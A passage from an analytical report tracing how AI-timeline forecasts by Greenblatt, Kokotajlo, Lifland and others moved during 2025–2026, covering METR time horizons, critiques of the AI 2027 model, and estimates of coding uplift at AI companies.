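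Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 400 times as long, so reaching it would take between eight and nine doublings, or four years at that pace. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at around that point.

Full automation by the start of 2029 would require much faster progress. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that the 80% horizon would reach a month by the start of 2028, which would require it to double every 96 days. He estimated that AI would then need about two more years to go from completing month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to 18 months. AI could shorten these delays by speeding up the work, but he did not expect it to remove them.

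The revision mostly affected the near term. His probability fell by ten points for the start of 2029 and by five for the start of 2033, so half of the probability he removed from the years before 2029 moved to the next four years. He noticed that the same evidence could support a higher figure for 2033, because another year of fast doublings made METR's trend more trustworthy, but he judged that the missing jump mattered more.

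Greenblatt disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about how likely the horizon's doublings were to speed up sharply. Greenblatt expected each doubling to take 170 days, and gave a 10% to 15% chance that doublings would average half that before the horizon reached a month. He thought Kokotajlo would put the chance at about 35%.

### Gains that looked hard to repeat

Other people doubted that companies could keep up the previous year's pace. AI companies had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also improve them at messier tasks such as booking a flight. Wiblin reports that the training mostly did not have this effect. A senior employee at one company told him that this had lengthened his own timelines, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

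Forecasters also worried about cost. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement appeared to come from longer reasoning on each question, which a company pays for every time someone asks one. Companies can afford to go from no reasoning time to a minute, but there are not enough chips in the world to go on to 100 minutes for ordinary use. Reinforcement learning was also expensive, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord estimated that this might use computing power a million times less efficiently than the older method of training models to predict the next word.

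FutureSearch also saw light evidence for a later date in AI companies' commercial priorities. In *AI 2027*, the leading company devotes most of its resources to AI for its own research, but by October 2025 OpenAI was putting effort into a video app and shopping features. Of the five companies FutureSearch looked at, only Anthropic seemed to be concentrating on coding agents to speed up its own work.

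None of these arguments included a date of its own, and Wiblin was not confident in the technical ones, because companies had found another method to scale up whenever one ran into diminishing returns. By July 2026, Wiblin (2026) had concluded in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that longer thinking time mattered less than people had believed. He also described coding agents as the companies' top priority in late 2025, which weakens FutureSearch's point.

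### Patel on models that do not learn

Patel's doubts came from trying to use the models. Patel (2025) wrote in June that he had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying up transcripts and picking out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at this, but he was more bothered that they did not get better. A model might pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended, whereas his human editors kept improving.

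He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

Patel's argument was about AI replacing office workers. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting enough data on each job. Patel thought that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He said his experience had lengthened his timelines, but he didn't say by how much.

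Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel more or less agreed about the taxes. He expected human-like learning by the end of 2028 because he thought automated coders would speed up the research needed to achieve it. Greenblatt objected that something other than learning held AI back on most useful tasks. At programming, for instance, models were still worse than a person given three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn from as few examples as the best humans do. If either is right, a forecaster could accept all of Patel's observations without changing their date for an Automated Coder.

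### Karpathy's decade

In October Patel published *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview that many people took as confirmation that the industry had been too optimistic. Karpathy was objecting to talk of 2025 as the year of agents. He expected it to take about a decade to build agents that you would hire in place of an employee or an intern. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before. Willison (2025) noticed that he and Karpathy defined agents differently, so their claims were compatible.

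Karpathy said the models were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. When Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years and not one or 50, Karpathy said his estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. The problems looked solvable but difficult to him, and when he averaged it out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

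He had firmer evidence on the narrower question of how well AI writes code. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a simple version of ChatGPT, and coding agents had been little help with most of it. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight chips in step during training, and the models kept suggesting the standard one instead. They were good at routine code and at Rust, a programming language he knew less well. He concluded that they were weakest at code nobody had written before. AI research needs a lot of such code, and he said this was partly why his timelines were longer than other people's.

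Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away" and quoted him calling the industry's work "slop". In the interview, Karpathy had said about a decade, and a few sentences after "slop" he said the models were amazing. The day after the interview came out, he wrote that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with people who dismissed AI altogether.

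A respected engineer's intuition, stated without probabilities, is a reason to keep some probability on much later dates, but it does not justify moving a forecast's median by any particular amount. The nanochat experience was better evidence about the automation of AI research, but it was a single project by an unusually skilled programmer.

### Coding agents after November 2025

Within weeks of the interview, agents became much more useful for programming. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and Wiblin writes that over December tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave it to work on sizeable projects on its own. People posted games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

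Wiblin knows of no new method behind this. More data and computing power had made the models less likely to get any single step wrong, which matters a great deal in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A modest improvement can therefore make an agent that was a nuisance quicker than doing the work yourself.

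The change was also visible in data that didn't rely on programmers' own accounts, which the METR trial had given good reason to distrust. By February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of the code changes submitted to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. By July, the rental price of one common AI chip had risen 50% since December, though it would normally have fallen. These figures show that people were using agents heavily and paying for them, but don't measure how much faster people worked.

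Karpathy changed his tone within two months of the interview, writing that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin calls this a complete reversal. The remark undercuts what Karpathy had said about coding tools in October, but it was about programming, and in it he did not withdraw his estimate that an agent that could replace an employee was a decade away.

By spring 2026, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months, well below the 170 days he had predicted, and several models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, which a footnote to the Redwood Research post specifies as perhaps 26%. That was almost the same as his January 2025 estimate, despite there being 15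 months less left, so the new evidence had offset his 2025 revision for that date.

It is harder to judge whether Patel was right. Agents became useful for software even though, as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on getting AI to learn from experience, so that limitation had not been the obstacle in software. But Patel had suggested in June that software might be an exception, because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. In July 2026, AIs were still struggling to manage a real shop and café, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

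## The AI 2027 authors' later dates, April 2025 to January 2026

Most forecasters who moved to later dates in 2025 left only one or two figures to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland left a record that goes back years, which the AI Futures Project compiled in January 2026. These are their median dates for AGI, which the group treats as roughly the same threshold as TED-AI:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
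|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

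Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough because the group estimated them from the odds he gave of AI matching human intelligence by 2040 (30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020).

The revisions of 2025 were small by the standards of this record. Kokotajlo's median moved 20 years earlier during 2020 alone, and Lifland's moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Kokotajlo also began moving later before *AI 2027* came out. He went from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the group's timelines model. He suspected that it convinced him because he had already seen gains from pretraining slow down. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.)

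### The dates at publication

*Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely on the important points. For timelines, he added, "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". In practice the 2027 date was the mode, since no author's overall median was that early.

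The group's headline threshold at the time was the superhuman coder, and Kokotajlo's median for it was 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* gave these medians for the people who built the model:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, extending METR's trend | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Second method, benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast, after adjustments | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

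The forecasters' uncertainty was much larger than the differences between their forecasts. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to some time after 2050. FutureSearch, which had helped write the forecast, still thought its co-authors' dates were too early. Schwarz set out its reasons separately in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*.

### How the April 2025 model reached 2027

The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it to the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought an 80% horizon of six months would be enough if METR used real work and timed the best people. For METR's actual tasks, he raised this to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's middle estimate was six weeks.

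Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. Both forecasters assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, and gave a 40% to 45% chance that each later one would take 10% less time than the one before. The horizon reaches Lifland's target after 73 months, in spring 2031, if all doublings take equally long, or after 37 months, in spring 2028, if they get quicker.

The model then adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AIs internally than they have released. It also includes a speedup in research from AI along the way, which brings the date forward a lot. With all of Lifland's settings at their middle values, the model's date for a superhuman coder is September 2028 if every doubling takes equally long and January 2027 if doublings get quicker.

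Lifland gave more weight to the second method. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, and then how much further progress a superhuman coder would require. They measured each remaining gap in months of progress at the pace of 2024:

| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
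|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The middle estimates add up to 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, which explains much of the gap between their dates. The largest disagreement was about feedback. FutureSearch thought that without automatic scores, an AI would have to work out the unclear and changing goals of dozens of people.

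### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It mainly criticized the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

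The forecasters had treated the 10% figure as certain, although it is one of the settings that affect the result most. To show how little METR's data narrows the forecast, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to it. Both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

The model's assumptions about AI speeding up research had problems too. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. For the second method, the forecasters had published a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used their own estimates of when AI would match the best humans.

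titotal did not offer a rival forecast, and doubted that anyone could make one precise enough to be useful. The critique ended by recommending plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most serious was a bug in the code that made AI speed up research too early. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, they meant the factor to be 1.87 halfway from today's AI to that coder, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug made the median forecast nine months later.

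Lifland had already changed the model in May, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The biggest change accounted for diminishing returns. In the revised model, each doubling of the total research done so far produces the same amount of progress, so each step takes twice as much work as the one before. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the two critics' corrections together moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

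The group kept the superexponential curve, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. It said it should have given this a higher probability than the original 45%.

The argument depends on what an infinite horizon means. titotal took it to mean completing a task that would take a person forever, whereas the group means only that there is no length of task at which hiring a person would be better. On the group's definition the trend must eventually bend upwards, but the definition does not determine when, or whether each doubling should be 10% or 2% quicker than the last. Another physicist, commenting on the AI Futures Project's December announcement, suggested that a horizon of about ten years would already be superhuman, because few people do more than ten years of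 pure software work in a career. Kokotajlo replied that it was reasonable to combine an ordinary exponential with such a lower target.

titotal was right that the model's precision was misleading. Corrections to the method moved its median by 27 months without any news about AI. The authors' answer was that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that publishing the model allowed critics to find the mistakes. That is a fair defence of publishing it, but not a reason for readers to have relied on its dates.

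### The AI Futures Model, step by step

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It follows one leading AI company from the present to superintelligence.

The simulation starts with the company's computing power and its human staff. Both keep growing, but more slowly as chips, investment, energy and recruits become harder to find. The company divides its computing power among training new models, running experiments and running the AIs that help with research.

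Programmers, human or AI, turn ideas into experiments, and the company needs computing power to run them. The results help it make its software more efficient, so that the same training compute produces a more capable model, though each further gain takes more research. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a company with four times the training compute and software three times as efficient has 12 times the effective compute.

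The model then uses METR's data to translate effective compute into coding ability. METR plots the time horizon against the date, but the model ties it to effective compute, so the horizon grows faster if research speeds up and more slowly if investment slows. An Automated Coder arrives when the 80% horizon reaches a set length. Lifland estimated that length at about 125 years, compared with ten years for a superhuman coder on METR's tasks in April. The increase is only three or four doublings, which take little time if doublings are getting quicker.

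AI takes over more and more of the coding before that point, so the company can set up experiments faster. But the company still has limited computing power to run them, which restricts how much research speeds up.

Better research taste eases that limit by making each experiment yield more. In the model, AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows. The group estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had gone from matching weak human performers to matching strong ones on other measures. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when an AI that can do all the coding also has the taste of the company's best researcher.

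Better AI speeds up research, which increases effective compute and produces still better AI. This loop accelerates by itself only if taste improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. With Lifland's middle settings it doesn't, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving after full automation. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. In the equivalent calculation in *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

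The new model has 33 parameters, making it more complicated than the one titotal had criticised for its complexity. The group says only some of the parameter values are based on data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used eight parameters, and its median for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. A forecaster can therefore get a date in the early 2030s with far fewer parameters, although a simple model can still be wrong about how long current trends in computing power and algorithms will last.

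### Where the extra years came from

With Lifland's middle settings, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one had put it in January 2027 with doublings that got quicker and in September 2028 with equal ones, so the new date was between three and five years later. The LessWrong version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), originally said about three years. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger figure, because the new model's middle settings also have doublings that get quicker:

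| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
| New settings, mostly for how the time horizon grows | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments, as well as labour | about 1 year later |

The change in the first row has two main causes. First, the April model ignored diminishing returns by implicitly assuming that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. Second, it overestimated the speedup from AIs partway to a superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the bug that titotal found, and the other half from an optimistic choice of formula.

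The group clearly attributes only 0.6 years of the five-year change, about an eighth, to new observations of AI progress in 2025. Those 0.6 years are part of the second row and reflect METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than the April settings predicted. Even this may overstate the slowdown, because the comparison left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability. The new projections for computing power and staff may also reflect things the group learned during the year, but it gives no figure for that.

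The other changes are still good reasons to prefer the later date. A model that leaves out the resources experiments require makes research look too easy to speed up, and the authors already had the information to see that in April. But the date moved mainly because of a revised estimate of how much an AI that can do part of a programmer's job speeds up research, and nobody had measured that well in either April or December.

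### How far the authors themselves moved

The authors' own dates moved less than the model's. If a bare year counts as the middle of that year, as it does in the group's records, these were the changes between April 2025 and January 2026:

| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
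| Lifland's median for automated coding | 2030 | mid-2032 | about 2 years |
| Model's date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's middle settings | January 2027 | December 2031 | about 5 years |

The third row understates how far Lifland moved, because his first date was for a superhuman coder and his second was for the easier AC. His dates still moved less than his model's, because he had never fully trusted it. In April he put a superhuman coder in 2030, at least a year later than either method's date, to allow for mistakes he might not have noticed. His forecast therefore already included part of the correction when the mistakes were found. In July he moved his AGI date to 2033, after corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035, after early results from the new model.

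Kokotajlo had made most of the change to his date before the new model was finished. He moved it to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and to "around 2030" in November, when he said events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. When the AI Futures Project published the model on 30 December, he kept his median the same but widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

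He was torn, because the model's dates were later than his intuition. Given how far AI had come in the previous five years, he felt that AC could not be more than five years away, but he decided that this intuition was probably wrong. When he replaced the model's curve with an ordinary exponential, he got 2034 for AC, or 2030 with the four-month doublings of recent years. He also extended the growth of AI companies' revenue, from about $20 billion a year, until it made up most of the world economy, which gave a date in the early 2030s.

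Kokotajlo knew that METR's trend had steepened since 2024, but he thought this was probably a temporary gain from expanding reinforcement learning, and that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He wrote that he would move his dates earlier if the benchmark trends kept up their pace or if AI revenue grew fourfold in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. These conditions make his forecast easier to check than most. His median of around 2030 was reasonable on the evidence he had, though it depended heavily on his guess that the recent acceleration would fade.

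### The dispute over the January headlines

In its January clarification, the AI Futures Project complained about coverage in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post. It said the coverage had confused modes with medians and Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's, and that three of the five had implied the authors were once confident of 2027.

The group accepted some of the blame. It had not presented its old medians or its new mode prominently. The model's website had also shown results with Lifland's settings by default, which visitors could easily take for the whole group's view despite a note in the corner identifying the settings as his. The group changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. It also wrote to every publication. In the comments on a forum copy of the clarification,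 the AI Futures Project reported that only one had replied, denying any error.

Like the journalists, a sympathetic reader of the AI Futures Project's December post described the change as a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and said such a drastic change had lost the authors some trust. Kokotajlo, replying to a different question under the same post, wrote that the authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, with his at 2028 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

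Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI moved about one year later, from 2027 to 2028, and his median moved two and a half years later. Comparing his old most likely year with his new median gives a delay of about three and a half years, but none of his forecasts moved that far after *AI 2027* came out.

The critics could have made a better case using Kokotajlo's earlier dates. His median was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, so he did once think AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. Measured from January 2025, his median moved later by about three and a half years. The group is right that he was never confident of 2027, but he had moved away from it only two months before publishing a scenario set in that year.

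The newspapers were therefore right that the dates had moved later. They moved by more than the time that had passed, since Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI grew from a little over three years in April 2025 to almost five in January 2026. The model's near-term odds changed even more sharply. In April the first method gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by August 2027, and the December model gave 9% by the same date. Anyone who had planned around the April odds had good reason to change their plans, but much less reason to conclude that AI was progressing more slowly, because most of the revision came from correcting the model.

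## The same authors' return to earlier dates, February to August 2026

In January 2026 Kokotajlo said two things would move his dates earlier: benchmark trends continuing at the same pace, and AI revenue growing fourfold over the year. By April the benchmark trend had continued, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. He moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

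### New settings in the December model

The AI Futures Project kept the model it had published in December and changed what went into it. These were the main changes:

| Input | Before | April 2026 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon data | METR's first task set | METR's enlarged set, plus results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Measurement |
| Current doubling time, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months | Judgement, guided by measurements |
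| Current doubling time, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | Judgement, guided by measurements |
| 80% time horizon needed for AC, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year | Judgement |

METR's estimate of the doubling time depended on the period: 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. Kokotajlo's figure of four months falls between these two, and Lifland's is slightly longer than both.

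Kokotajlo made the cut from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him, not because of a measurement. This reasoning is sound if the model was more useful than you would expect from its time horizon, because a shorter horizon might then be enough to replace programmers. But the horizon of Opus 4.6 was also one of the data points behind the faster doubling time, so if he was impressed only by what METR had already measured, he counted the same evidence twice.

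A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. It starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, about what Opus 4.6 had in February, and leaves out everything else in the model:

| Settings | Wait if all doublings take equally long | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-month doublings, 3-year requirement | 69 months | 40 months |
| 4-month doublings, 3-year requirement | 50 months | 29 months |
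| 4-month doublings, 1-year requirement | 44 months | 27 months |

The new doubling time, which has some data behind it, accounts for most of the change in both columns. But the choice between the columns matters at least as much as either change, and the data barely constrain it. METR had made this complaint in February, finding that the setting for how quickly doublings speed up could by itself move the model's date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

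The group gave two other reasons for its April revision. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Also, some researchers at AI companies whom the group respects still predicted automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave their opinion a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This is a reason to consider the researchers' view, but they already held it before April, so it hardly explains why the group changed its date then.

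### Grading the world against the scenario

*AI 2027* contained many dated predictions, so its authors could forecast without relying on the model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario, as a pace multiplier where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast.

For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025, when the scenario came out, to $500 billion in October, six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two or three months. The actual rise took more than twice as long, which is roughly 0.4x the scenario's pace.

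Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. But the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%.

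Progress on METR's 80% time horizon could count as either on schedule or well behind, depending on the baseline. It was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived on the scenario's schedule, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category and got between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as about 65%. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they did not want one topic to dominate. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

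To turn a pace into a date, they stretched the scenario. Coding is fully automated at about the start of 2027 in this calculation, 1.75 years after the scenario begins in April 2025:

*date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace*

| Pace | Date for AC |
|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |
| 75% | about August 2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 60% | March 2028 |

In July they added a note saying that new data had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which gave a date in mid-2027.

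Most of the full-year difference between this date and February's mid-2028 comes from a change in method. In February the authors also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which pushed their date from December 2027 to mid-2028. The August formula has no such allowance, and its date is only about four months earlier than December 2027.

In August the group also dropped its predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the disappointing SWE-bench result, because they were old. That by itself would have raised the average somewhat. But the worst result in August was for public attention to AI, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves, and leaving it out would have raised the average further.

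### The shortfall in research speedup

One prediction was how much AI would speed up AI companies' own software research. In February, this was progressing at 17% of the scenario's pace. A critic argued that it was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% average hid the shortfall by combining it with measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction.

The authors attributed the 17% mostly to a mistake about the starting point. They now thought AI had been speeding up research less in April 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. Suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.6x over a year, but it really rises from 1.0x to 1.3x. The gain is the same, but uplift ends the year only at the scenario's starting point, so its measured pace is zero. The real case was close to this example, since their estimate of uplift for the end of 2025 was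 similar to their original estimate for the beginning of the scenario.

That answers the claim that uplift was growing only a sixth as fast as predicted. The problem remains, though, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research enough to go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. If uplift starts lower and grows at the same rate, it reaches that level later. The average is also weak evidence of how fast progress would be afterwards. Everything graded so far comes from the part of the scenario in which AI improves at a fairly ordinary rate, and anyone who stretches the whole timeline by one factor is assuming that the rest will run late in the same proportion.

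By August, the scenario's events had also matched reality only in part. The AI Futures Project thought the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects and puts huge resources into computing power, but as far as the group knew, this had not happened. The scenario's gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was close to the group's estimate of seven months.

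A harsher comparison appeared in November. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's task lengths with figures OpenAI and Google had released on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long for both companies. Part of that gap exists because the scenario's curve was about tasks like METR's, which are tidier than ordinary company work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Four months is a short period, but the difference in tasks explains this result less well, because company work that was harder by a constant factor would shorten the time horizon without slowing its growth rate.

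### From time horizon to uplift

In August the group reduced its reliance on METR's chart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave two familiar reasons: nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, and people disagree widely about how much the doublings will speed up.

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

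- AI currently makes coding 2x as fast.
- The extra speed, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles every five months.
- An AC arrives when uplift reaches 20x.

The method tracks uplift minus 1 because an AI that is no help at all has an uplift of 1x. With an uplift of 2x, the extra speed is 1. At 20x it is 19. The wait is therefore:

*months = doubling time × log₂(extra speed needed / extra speed now)*

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months each that is 21 months, and counting from the middle of August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

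| Input changed | New value | Date for AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.2x | May 2029 |
| | 1.5x | October 2028 |
| | 4x | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| | 7 months | February 2029 |
| | 10 months | March 2030 |
| Uplift at AC | 10x | December 2027 |
| | 32x | September 2028 |
| | 100x | May 2029 |

The forecast date is least sensitive to the required uplift, which nobody can observe yet. Making it five times larger adds only a year. This is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizon, where estimates of the requirement have ranged from weeks to centuries. The doubling time matters more, because the whole wait grows or shrinks in proportion to it.

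The forecast is also sensitive to current uplift when that uplift is low. At 1.04x, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lower bound, the extra speed of 0.04 has to double almost nine times, so the date is April 2030. The difference between a 4% and a 20% coding speedup today changes the forecast by almost a year, though few programmers could tell the two apart.

### What is known about the three inputs

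Kokotajlo took his lower bound from METR's second trial with programmers, which probably understated the effect. His highest figure came from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, in which the average answer was 4x for Claude Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all the human work in AI research, and the figure would presumably be higher for coding alone. Kokotajlo chose 2x as a compromise.

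In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had not made clear what the 4x figure from its survey meant or how much it believed the figure, and had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. If the figure were right, he would have radically shortened his timelines. An earlier Anthropic survey, about Opus 4.6, had only 16 respondents, whose answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x.

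The doubling time relies on the same surveys. Anthropic's staff had reported a median of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the extra speed rose twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and the group corrected for this by treating it as if it had been released when the trend predicted. This raised the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer.

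He argued that exaggeration by employees matters little here unless it is getting worse. This holds if people always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, since halving both 0.25 and 3 leaves the growth unchanged. But the two surveys may not be comparable. The first gave a median among people chosen for being among the heaviest users of Claude Code. The second gave a geometric mean, and outsiders know very little about who answered. With only two data points, any difference between the groups directly affects the estimated doubling time.

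Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift without using self-reported speedups. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that writing code had taken half of a researcher's time before AI. Under a standard economic formula, that share makes a researcher's total output the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If AI multiplied code by eight and helped with nothing else, output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

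Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75x and 2.91x across the values he considered plausible for how well code and other work substitute for each other. If thinking and planning were a severe bottleneck, researchers would have spent their saved hours on those, and the amount of code would not have grown eightfold. If AI helps less with high-stakes code, the range falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

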